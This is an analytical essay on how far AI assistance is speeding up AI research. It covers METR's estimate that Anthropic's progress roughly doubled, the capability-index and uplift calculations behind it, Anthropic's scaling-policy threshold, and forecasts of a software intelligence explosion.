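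Anthropic is much more sceptical than Greenblatt about how far uplift speeds up overall progress. In April it said that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. If that uplift was really 4×, Anthropic would need 40×, whereas Greenblatt expects about 5× to be enough. Anthropic has not published its method. The gap may be because Anthropic did not take the survey's 4× literally either, and the real uplift was much lower.

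The conversion can also mislead in the other direction, because it counts all labour equally. A small uplift can save weeks if it speeds up work that is delaying a model, such as repairing a crashed training run, but even a large uplift won't get the model finished sooner if nobody was waiting for the work.

METR points out that acceleration also becomes visible only once a developer has trained a model with the improved software, and that estimating AI's share of it requires separating out the effects of human research and larger training runs. In November METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic was about 1.9 times its historical rate on well-defined tasks. If faster work were the only cause, Greenblatt's formula would require an uplift of nearly 5×.

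## METR's measurement of the pace of progress at Anthropic

METR based its figure of 1.9 on the test scores of Anthropic's successive models, rather than on lines of code or people's impressions of their own speed. Those scores have risen faster since about October 2025. It is harder to establish how much faster, and how much of the change AI assistance explains, partly because Anthropic has kept most of the relevant evidence private.

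### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Anthropic also shared measurements from the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as calling this access unprecedented.

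The data on unreleased models matter most for measuring the pace. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try these models itself, but received their benchmark scores and the date each became available to most of Anthropic's employees. With those dates, METR could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones. Someone who saw only public releases would mistake a company's decision to hold models back for a slowdown, even if its researchers were already using those models to build the next ones.

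Anthropic could redact any information that was not public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not show, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The benchmark scores are the main evidence that outsiders can examine.

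### How the index works

A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because models soon pass nearly all of its tasks. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. In essence, the index assigns each model a level of capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. This method can compare an old model with a new one even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as models in between were tested on both the easy benchmarks and the hard ones.

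Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI, which also covers its unreleased models. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. The pseudonymous dprkay notes in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. If that relation holds, time horizons double in half the time when the index rises twice as fast.

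To estimate the acceleration, one can fit a line with a bend in it. In its simplest form,

A(t) = A₀ + b(t − T) before the date T

A(t) = A₀ + rb(t − T) after it

where A is the index score of the best model so far, A₀ is its value at the bend, b is the old yearly gain, and r is the acceleration. METR put the bend at October 2025 and compared progress since then with progress from March 2024 up to that date. The recent trend in its graph is about 29 points a year by dprkay's reading, so an acceleration of 1.9 implies that scores had been rising by about 15 points a year before.

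METR's 95% confidence interval for r runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, r ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption matters because the newest models score at the top of the scale, where few tests are hard enough to separate them. If the index makes the distance between two hard tests too large, any model that moves from one to the other will seem to have improved more than it has.

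The wider range therefore better reflects what the public scores can establish. They make it likely that progress sped up, but they can't show whether the pace rose modestly or nearly tripled. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, based partly on the evidence it could not publish. Most of the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

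Even so, the result is higher than informed observers had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose conversion of uplift into acceleration was described earlier, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Anthropic's trend and everybody's

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making the later rise look too steep, in which case 1.4 would be closer to the truth. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would inflate their scores and make 1.9 the fairer comparison. The published scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

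Time horizons provide a rough check. Their doubling time fell from 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025 to about 110 in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. For the leading models of all companies, that is a speedup of 1.2 to 1.7 times, with 1.4 in the middle. METR changed its tasks over this period, so the agreement could be a coincidence, but it gives some reason to think the field as a whole has sped up by less than a factor of two.

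The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more specific explanation for the gap. A November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that the best scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and they owe much of their skill to training on whole tasks with a verifier. The acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had doubled the field's pace again, the field should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it is not. Each company has sped up once, and Anthropic might simply have made the same change in training a year after OpenAI did.

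This account fits the figure of 1.4 well, as well as METR's judgement that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025. It is less able to explain why progress should still be fast a year later, unless the new kind of training raised the pace permanently, as it seems to have done at OpenAI. METR saw Anthropic's data on this training and could test the idea better than outsiders can, but most of its evidence on the causes is not public. Future scores would help to separate the explanations, because Anthropic's pace should rise again as agents improve if AI assistance is the main cause, but stay roughly where it is if Anthropic was catching up. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should also rise at companies that adopted reasoning models early.

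### A bend or a jump

The slope after October 2025 depends on only a handful of models, and one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually strong. It also belonged to a new family of models above Anthropic's Opus line. A single large improvement can look like a change of pace for a while. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and one model adds an extra 6 points before the old pace resumes. The total gain over the first year is 21 points, or 1.4 times the usual pace. Over two years it is 36 points instead of 30, or 1.2 times. This apparent acceleration keeps shrinking as time passes, whereas a lasting change of pace would hold the ratio at 1.4.

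Mowshowitz acknowledges that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make this much less plausible because they continue to rise above the old trend. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

But the two explanations can be combined. When dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards, the data fitted quite well with a slope 1.63 times the old one. In a version that allowed ten weeks for researchers to benefit from Mythos before the slope changed, the new slope was 1.69 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which is evidence against a jump caused by model size alone. dprkay is unsure whether this conclusion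 applies to the jump itself or only to the steeper trend after it. From the public data, a reasonable estimate is that Anthropic's lasting pace is between 1.4 and 1.9 times the old one, with considerable uncertainty on both sides.

### How much of the acceleration AI explains

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI assistance would account for 0.8 of the old pace, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate. METR stresses that the 80% estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

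The interviews suggest how AI could have such an effect. One researcher told METR that staff left some experiments undone when testing an idea took a day or two of programming, and that with AI assistance they now try far more ideas. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes cited hiring as a factor, and one of them called it the biggest. Hiring can explain an acceleration only if the workforce grew faster than before, since ordinary growth was already part of the old pace. METR looked at headcount data, but the public cannot check how much growth it found. Another researcher favoured a different cause other than AI, which Anthropic redacted entirely.

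According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. So most of AI's effect on the pace of progress must come from helping people. This fits the evidence that agents are good at engineering and weak at choosing among research directions.

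A year at 1.9 times the old pace puts Anthropic about 11 months ahead of where its old trend would have taken it. The lead is about five months at 1.4 times the old pace, five weeks at the low extreme of 1.1, and nearly two years at the high extreme of 2.9. AI assistance accounts for at most about nine of the 11 months, and probably fewer, because the 80% applies to October 2026 and other causes mattered more at the start. This is still far more than a developer could gain by speeding up a few routines. The 1% saving in Gemini's training time gained about two days.

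### From capabilities to labour

Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tries to estimate the uplift from AI using the faster pace of progress, and concludes that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The argument has three steps, and each depends on a different assumption.

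**From capabilities to software progress.** This step has the same form as Greenblatt's conversion, which took software's share of earlier progress to be two-thirds. If that share was s, and compute keeps growing as before, then

A = sR + (1 − s)

where A is the acceleration of capabilities and R is the acceleration of software progress. Since only software has sped up, it must have sped up by more than the total. For A = 2, R is 2.5 if software was responsible for two-thirds of earlier progress and 3 if it was responsible for half. Cotra gives roughly this range, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because both the overall speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain. The step relies on the index to track effective compute. If Anthropic's models have become better at benchmark tasks than at other work, R will be too high.

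**From software progress to labour.** The next step also follows Greenblatt's conversion, but in reverse. With compute for experiments growing as before,

R = U^λ, and so U = R^(1/λ)

where U is the uplift and λ is the weight of labour relative to compute. Cotra treats the two as about equally important, which makes λ one half and U the square of R. Software progress that is two to three times as fast then requires an uplift of four to nine times.

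No other assumption has as much influence on the answer, as the following calculations show.

| Acceleration due to AI | Software's share of earlier progress | Software progress | Uplift if λ = 0.7 | Uplift if λ = 0.5 | Uplift if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0× | 1/2 | 3.0× | 4.8× | 9× | 39× |
| 2.0× | 2/3 | 2.5× | 3.7× | 6.3× | 21× |
| 1.8× | 2/3 | 2.2× | 3.1× | 4.8× | 14× |
| 1.4× | 2/3 | 1.6× | 2.0× | 2.6× | 4.8× |

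The row for 1.8× leaves out the fifth of a doubling that METR attributes to other causes. The last row applies if AI caused all the acceleration that METR found across developers.

Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Before AI assistance, hiring and additional compute made up for this. Once progress speeds up, Anthropic uses up the easy ideas sooner, but its human workforce grows no faster, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the uplift estimate from 4–9x at the start of the acceleration to about 10x today.

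A simple example gives a similar number. Suppose software efficiency used to double every year, and each doubling doubles the labour needed to keep up the same pace. After six months at 2.5 times the old speed, efficiency has gone through 1.25 doublings instead of 0.5. Labour must be 2^0.75, or about 1.7, times as productive to compensate for the extra 0.75 doublings, which raises the required uplift from 6.3× to about 10.5×. The required uplift would be about 8× if AI had been driving the acceleration for only three months, and nearly 18× if it had been doing so for a year. If ideas were not getting harder to find, it would remain 6.3×.

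Cotra means uplift in Greenblatt's strict sense and compares it to a time warp that gives researchers ten days for every day that passes outside. Cotra finds the figure surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their gain from internal models at about 12 times. Those reports came from emoji polls on Slack, and METR treats them as very loose evidence. Earlier surveys showed that people easily overestimate such gains.

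The change in the answers may be more useful than their level. In March the median answer at Anthropic was 4×, so the reported gain has roughly tripled, although the two polls used different questions and methods. Greenblatt guessed an uplift of about 1.6× for the first half of 2026, while Kwa (2026) estimated 2.5× from the amount of code. If the true uplift has also tripled, it is now between about 5× and 7.5×.

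Anthropic's September paper on measuring the pace of AI development points to the lower part of that range. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, measured by the human working time involved. Even if that part now takes people no time, a total uplift of ten would require them to do the remaining 74% of the work 7.4 times as fast as they could without AI (0.74/7.4 = 1/10). That is hard to believe for meetings, reading and deciding what to try. An uplift of 4.8 would require them to do it about 3.6 times as fast, which is still high but easier to reconcile with what agents do for research engineers. Claude's share was rising quickly and was probably larger by October, so a higher uplift is possible. But the assumptions that lead to 4.8 are at least as reasonable as those that lead to ten.

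### Compute as a possible bottleneck

The right-hand columns of the table are also relevant to whether a shortage of compute will hold progress back. If experiments mattered so much that λ was only 0.3, labour would have had to become more than twenty times as productive to double the pace of progress. Nobody at Anthropic reports a gain that large, so either compute is not yet so severe a limit, or AI caused much less than a doubling.

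In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) draws a similar conclusion about the view of economists who expect the slowest input to set the pace of progress. Growth in compute has not sped up, so on this view additional labour should have made little difference, yet progress seems to have doubled in pace. Davidson takes this to rule out the strongest version of the view, but not a version in which compute becomes the limit somewhat later, which always seemed more plausible. The argument depends on AI assistance having caused the acceleration, but Davidson thinks some of the acceleration came from improvements becoming easier to find, as with reinforcement learning, the training on scored attempts that produced the reasoning models. To the extent that this explains the faster pace, the pace is little evidence of how far labour can substitute for compute.

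*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, outsiders can't tell whether METR examined the supply of chips in detail and found it sufficient, or just saw no sign of trouble so far. OpenAI's researchers filled freed chips within a week, which shows that researchers at a leading company can want to run more experiments than its chips allow. Progress may still keep accelerating if agents help researchers choose smaller or better experiments.

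### Clear answers and hidden evidence

AECI measures work that a developer can specify exactly and grade. Epoch AI similarly warns that the acceleration it found earlier may have been smaller for tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Such tasks include choosing research directions, interpreting unclear requests and writing code that must remain easy to change, and agents have done worse at them. METR acknowledges that the link between its benchmark result and broader abilities is uncertain. The result therefore supports earlier dates more strongly for well-specified software work than for open-ended research.

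Tuning to benchmarks could also produce a false bend, but only if Anthropic changed this practice around October 2025. If it had always trained its models on tasks resembling those in its index, the scores would be too high throughout but the acceleration would be about right. nostalgebraist notes that the bend also appears in Epoch AI's ordinary index, which doesn't use Anthropic's internal models or its version of the scores, so the company's choice of benchmarks is unlikely to have created it. The bend could still come from Anthropic concentrating more on the kinds of task that all such indexes contain.

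Saturation adds to the uncertainty. As models pass nearly everything on the older tests, the positions of the newest models depend on a few hard benchmarks, so misjudging the difficulty of one has a larger effect on the slope. dprkay suggests that progress on the index could also look more linear than it is because people design new benchmarks to challenge the current models.

The public also has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Mowshowitz believes METR has a stronger case than it could make in public, and he may be right, since METR's team reached a firmer conclusion than the index alone would justify. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together, so the redacted evidence is not a simple proof that progress has doubled.

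METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any finding on this.

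Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. In comments that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's judgement without making those details public.

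### Anthropic's threshold

Whether the pace has really doubled has practical consequences for Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
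- It can plausibly attribute this to AI automating research and development, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's treatment of the subject in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could automate all of the work.

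Anthropic's next risk report appeared on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that Anthropic did not plan to release. The company again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had become too easy, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

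METR read a private version in which Anthropic was less sure that the acceleration was below two. The company's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It told Anthropic that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The uncertainty is far larger than the 0.03 difference, but a reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic believed.

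METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) together with its assessment on 5 November. In the review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In an essay of 12 September, while METR's team was still working, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers to improve their models more slowly (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In early November, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it.

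The policy's wording allows for that disagreement. METR compared the recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic progressed slowly for a time before late 2025, as METR thinks possible, the acceleration against that stricter baseline would be less than a factor of 1.9. The policy also refers to capabilities overall, while METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks. And if AI accounts for only 80% of a doubling, AI alone has not doubled the pace, although the policy does not clearly require it to.

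On 10 November, in an amended version of the filing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy, expecting a doubled pace is enough, so Anthropic did not have to settle whether AI had already doubled it. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including the forecasts that would let outsiders judge its expectation.

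## Forecasts of whether faster software work compounds

Unlike Anthropic, many other forecasters have published their reasoning. Most accept that agents already speed up AI research. They disagree about whether each gain brings the next one sooner, so that the gains compound, or whether progress slows once agents have taken over the work that is easy to check.

### The milestones of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario depends on the *superhuman coder*, an AI system that does the coding in AI research as well as a company's best engineer. With 5% of its compute, the company could run 30 such agents for every human researcher, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast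 as that engineer. One method in a supplement to the scenario, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, estimates when this milestone will arrive by extending METR's trend in time horizons.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assumed that the coder would arrive in March 2027 and estimated what would follow. For each milestone, they guessed how long people would need to reach the next one without AI and with a fixed supply of chips, and how many times faster AI would make software progress.

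| Milestone | Median date | Years to the next milestone, people only | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5× |
| Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the best person at all of AI research | July 2027 | 19 | 25× |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best person | November 2027 | 95 | 250× |
| Superintelligence, much better than the best person at every cognitive task | April 2028 | | 2,000× |

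People would need about four years to get from the coder to the researcher. AI multiplies the pace by 5 at the start and by 25 at the end, or by roughly 11 in between (√(5 × 25)). At that pace, the four years of work take a little over four months. The later gaps are much larger, but the multiplier grows at least as fast, so each still takes only months. The 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

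The multiplier of 5 comes from dividing research into two activities. The coder would implement experiments about 100 times as fast, while people would still select them, which includes interpreting the results. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold speedup in implementation makes research five times as fast only if implementation used to take 81% of the time. If researchers spend half their time on code, as Kwa assumed, research becomes just under twice as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore need other gains to reach 5. For example, companies now spread their chips over several projects, partly to keep the chips busy while people write code. If code took no time, a company could concentrate its chips on its best ideas.

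In the forecast, going from the coder to the researcher means going from work that can be tested quickly to long projects. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first coder would already have the skills for this. They gave a 55% chance that it would need new training tasks, such as managing a team of coders or predicting how an experiment will turn out, and noted that correct answers for such tasks are hard to get. In the remaining 30% of cases, the obstacle is scientific, perhaps because current training methods need a kind of automatic check that research does not offer. People might then take about five years to invent a new method.

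At 5 to 25 times the normal pace, even those five years become about five months. So the forecast is still for fast progress even if AI finds long projects hard, as long as a great deal of fast coding helps researchers find the missing method. The 2027 dates depend more on that assumption than on when the coder arrives, and there is little evidence on it. In the open-ended experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, agents ran hundreds of trials but were poor at judging which results to believe.

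### Dates that moved later and back again

The AI 2027 forecasters have revised their dates several times. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) records a first correction in May 2025, which moved Eli Lifland's dates noticeably but not greatly later. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original model and put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

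The new milestone was the Automated Coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians drifting later during 2025, then moving quickly back in early 2026.

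By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had three ways to date the Automated Coder, based on time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift, and they gave similar answers. The group gave most weight to uplift. In its simplest form, this method assumes that the part of uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

time left = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Here U is today's coding uplift, U* is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2×, 20× and five months, which give 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, and a date in spring 2028. If today's uplift was really 1.5×, the date would be only one doubling, or five months, later. The doubling time matters more. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

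This calculation doesn't account for whether the remaining coding tasks are the same kind as the ones AI already speeds up. If the last tenth of the work consists of keeping a huge codebase coherent for years, uplift could grow steadily for a while and then stall well short of 20×. The group's full model allows for a long tail of hard tasks, but a forecaster has to guess the shape of that tail.

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to imply that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most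 bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive work will arrive before 2028.

They checked the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out gives late 2027, and extending self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7×, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a slower pace in May. These methods are not fully independent, because most of them draw on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself.

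In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities in *AI 2027* were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group raised this to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. Some events in the scenario had not happened, such as China merging its AI companies into one national project. In August, the group judged AI's speedup of research to be much further behind schedule than most other quantities, but in November Lifland and colleagues put this speedup five months ahead of the scenario.

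A reversal this large in three months is better evidence that nobody could measure the quantity well than that it changed quickly. By Greenblatt's conversion, a 1.7-fold acceleration of capabilities requires software progress about 2.05 times as fast as without AI, whereas the superhuman coder, one of the scenario's milestones, was supposed to make it five times as fast.

### How the loop could feed itself

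In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought assumes that AI can already do all AI research, including long projects and the choice of research direction, and asks what happens if the supply of chips stays fixed. The argument gives no date because it assumes the step that other forecasters find hardest to date.

AI researchers would be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, while an agent uses about 500,000 tokens to do a working day's worth of research. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Each software improvement then lets the same chips run more or better researchers, which look for the next improvement, but improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

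The balance between the two depends on a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling efficiency again in the same time as the last doubling requires √2, or 1.41, times the effort. But the last doubling also doubled the number of AI systems doing the research, so the next one takes 1.41/2 = 71% as long. If r is one half, keeping the same pace requires four times the effort, but only twice the effort is available, so the next doubling takes twice as long.

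The table starts from a first doubling that takes six months and ignores any waste from researchers duplicating one another's work.

| r | Effort needed to keep the pace after a doubling | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41× | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78× | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 24 months |
| 1 | 2× | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
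| 0.8 | 2.38× | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12 | 44 months |
| 0.5 | 4× | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15½ years |

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in theory software becomes infinitely good in a finite time. In reality, r must eventually fall below 1, because a given chip can only do so much. Forecasters who expect a *software intelligence explosion* think r starts above 1 and stays there long enough for years of progress to happen in months.

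Duplication changes the numbers but not the dividing line at 1. In the usual notation, software quality A grows according to

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is research effort, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ is how much output rises when researchers work in parallel. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, and r is λ/β.

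### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the effort behind it. If efficiency doubled every six months while the number of researchers doubled every year, r would be 2. For language models, Forethought settled on an efficiency doubling time of six months, between evidence of eight months for training and about four months for running them. Efficiency in image recognition had doubled more slowly, every 15 or 16 months. Forethought measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster, which would put r above 1.

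In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r separately for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three intervals include values at which progress would fade. From the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, r stayed constant and nothing else slowed the process, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

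Researchers and compute grew together in the past, so some of the gains attributed to researchers came from compute, which biases these estimates upward. Suppose that compute for experiments grew as fast as the number of researchers, and that each contributed half of the gains. An estimated r of 1.4 would then be only 0.7 for a loop in which compute stays fixed, and progress would slow down. Most estimates are also biased downward because they leave out improvements made after the main training run and treat a more capable AI researcher as no more than a larger number of ordinary ones. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure effort by counting published authors, which could bias their estimates either way.

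In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to adjust for the role of compute and for AI becoming smarter. They estimated r at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They then simulated the loop many times with compute held constant, drawing random values for r, for the initial speedup from full automation (2 to 32 times, with a median of 8), and for how far software can improve before it reaches a hard limit (6 to 16 factors of ten).

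| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

The 60% figure depends heavily on the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so making software progress eight times faster produces four years of total progress in one year, even if r is 1 and the speedup doesn't compound. The value of r matters more for the second row, because ten years of progress in one year usually requires the pace to keep rising. By their rough comparison, the median forecast in *AI 2027* is faster than about 80% of their simulations. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers, especially the distance to the limit.

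The simplest version of the model also assumes that software improves continuously. In practice, most improvements take effect only with the next training run, which can last months. Once doublings take less time than a training run, the length of the run limits progress, however high r is. Developers could use part of each gain to shorten training runs, and Davidson and Houlden found that their main conclusions held when they assumed this. The AI Futures Project added training runs to its own model in August and found that very fast explosions became less likely.

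### Whether experiments can hold the loop back

The main objection to all of these models is that research also needs compute. Researchers learn which ideas work by running experiments, and twenty million AI researchers with the same chips cannot run more of them than a few thousand people could. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour can partly replace compute, using the same kind of formula that Kwa used for code and other work at σ = 1. If labour and compute count equally in that formula, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research ten times as fast. If every result instead requires a fixed number of chip-hours, most of the extra labour is useless.

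Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whether this helps depends on how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute of a company's largest training run, and the company has enough compute for a hundred experiments a month. Its researchers then find an algorithm that is twice as efficient. If they can keep testing ideas on models as capable as before, each experiment needs half the compute, and they can run two hundred. But the company will probably use the new algorithm to train a more capable model with the same compute. If experiments have to keep up with that model, each one takes as much compute as before, and the number stays at a hundred.

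Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion could not happen if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest runs. Better algorithms alone would not help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and final runs by the same factor. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Researchers have long predicted some properties of large models from very small ones, but the tricks from the NanoGPT speedrun show that such predictions can be doubtful for a particular idea. The answer probably depends on the kind of work. A faster kernel needs no large trial, but a new way of training a model to plan for weeks may be impossible to judge in a small one.

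As Davidson argued, Anthropic's acceleration counts against the strongest form of the objection, but only if compute growth did not also speed up. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more chips. If Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as its trend implied, Greenblatt's formula would give an acceleration of 1.24 times (⅔ × 2^0.45 + ⅓) without any help from AI.

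Tadepalli also tests the large uplifts that others have inferred. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the same formula implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than its best models, and Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI's survey asked how much headcount or compute respondents would give up to keep the best agents rather than go back to GPT-5.2. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of compute, and Tadepalli converts each to an uplift of about 1.3×. The full uplift is higher, because this measures the gain over an older model rather than over no AI, but the correction would have to be large to reach 7×.

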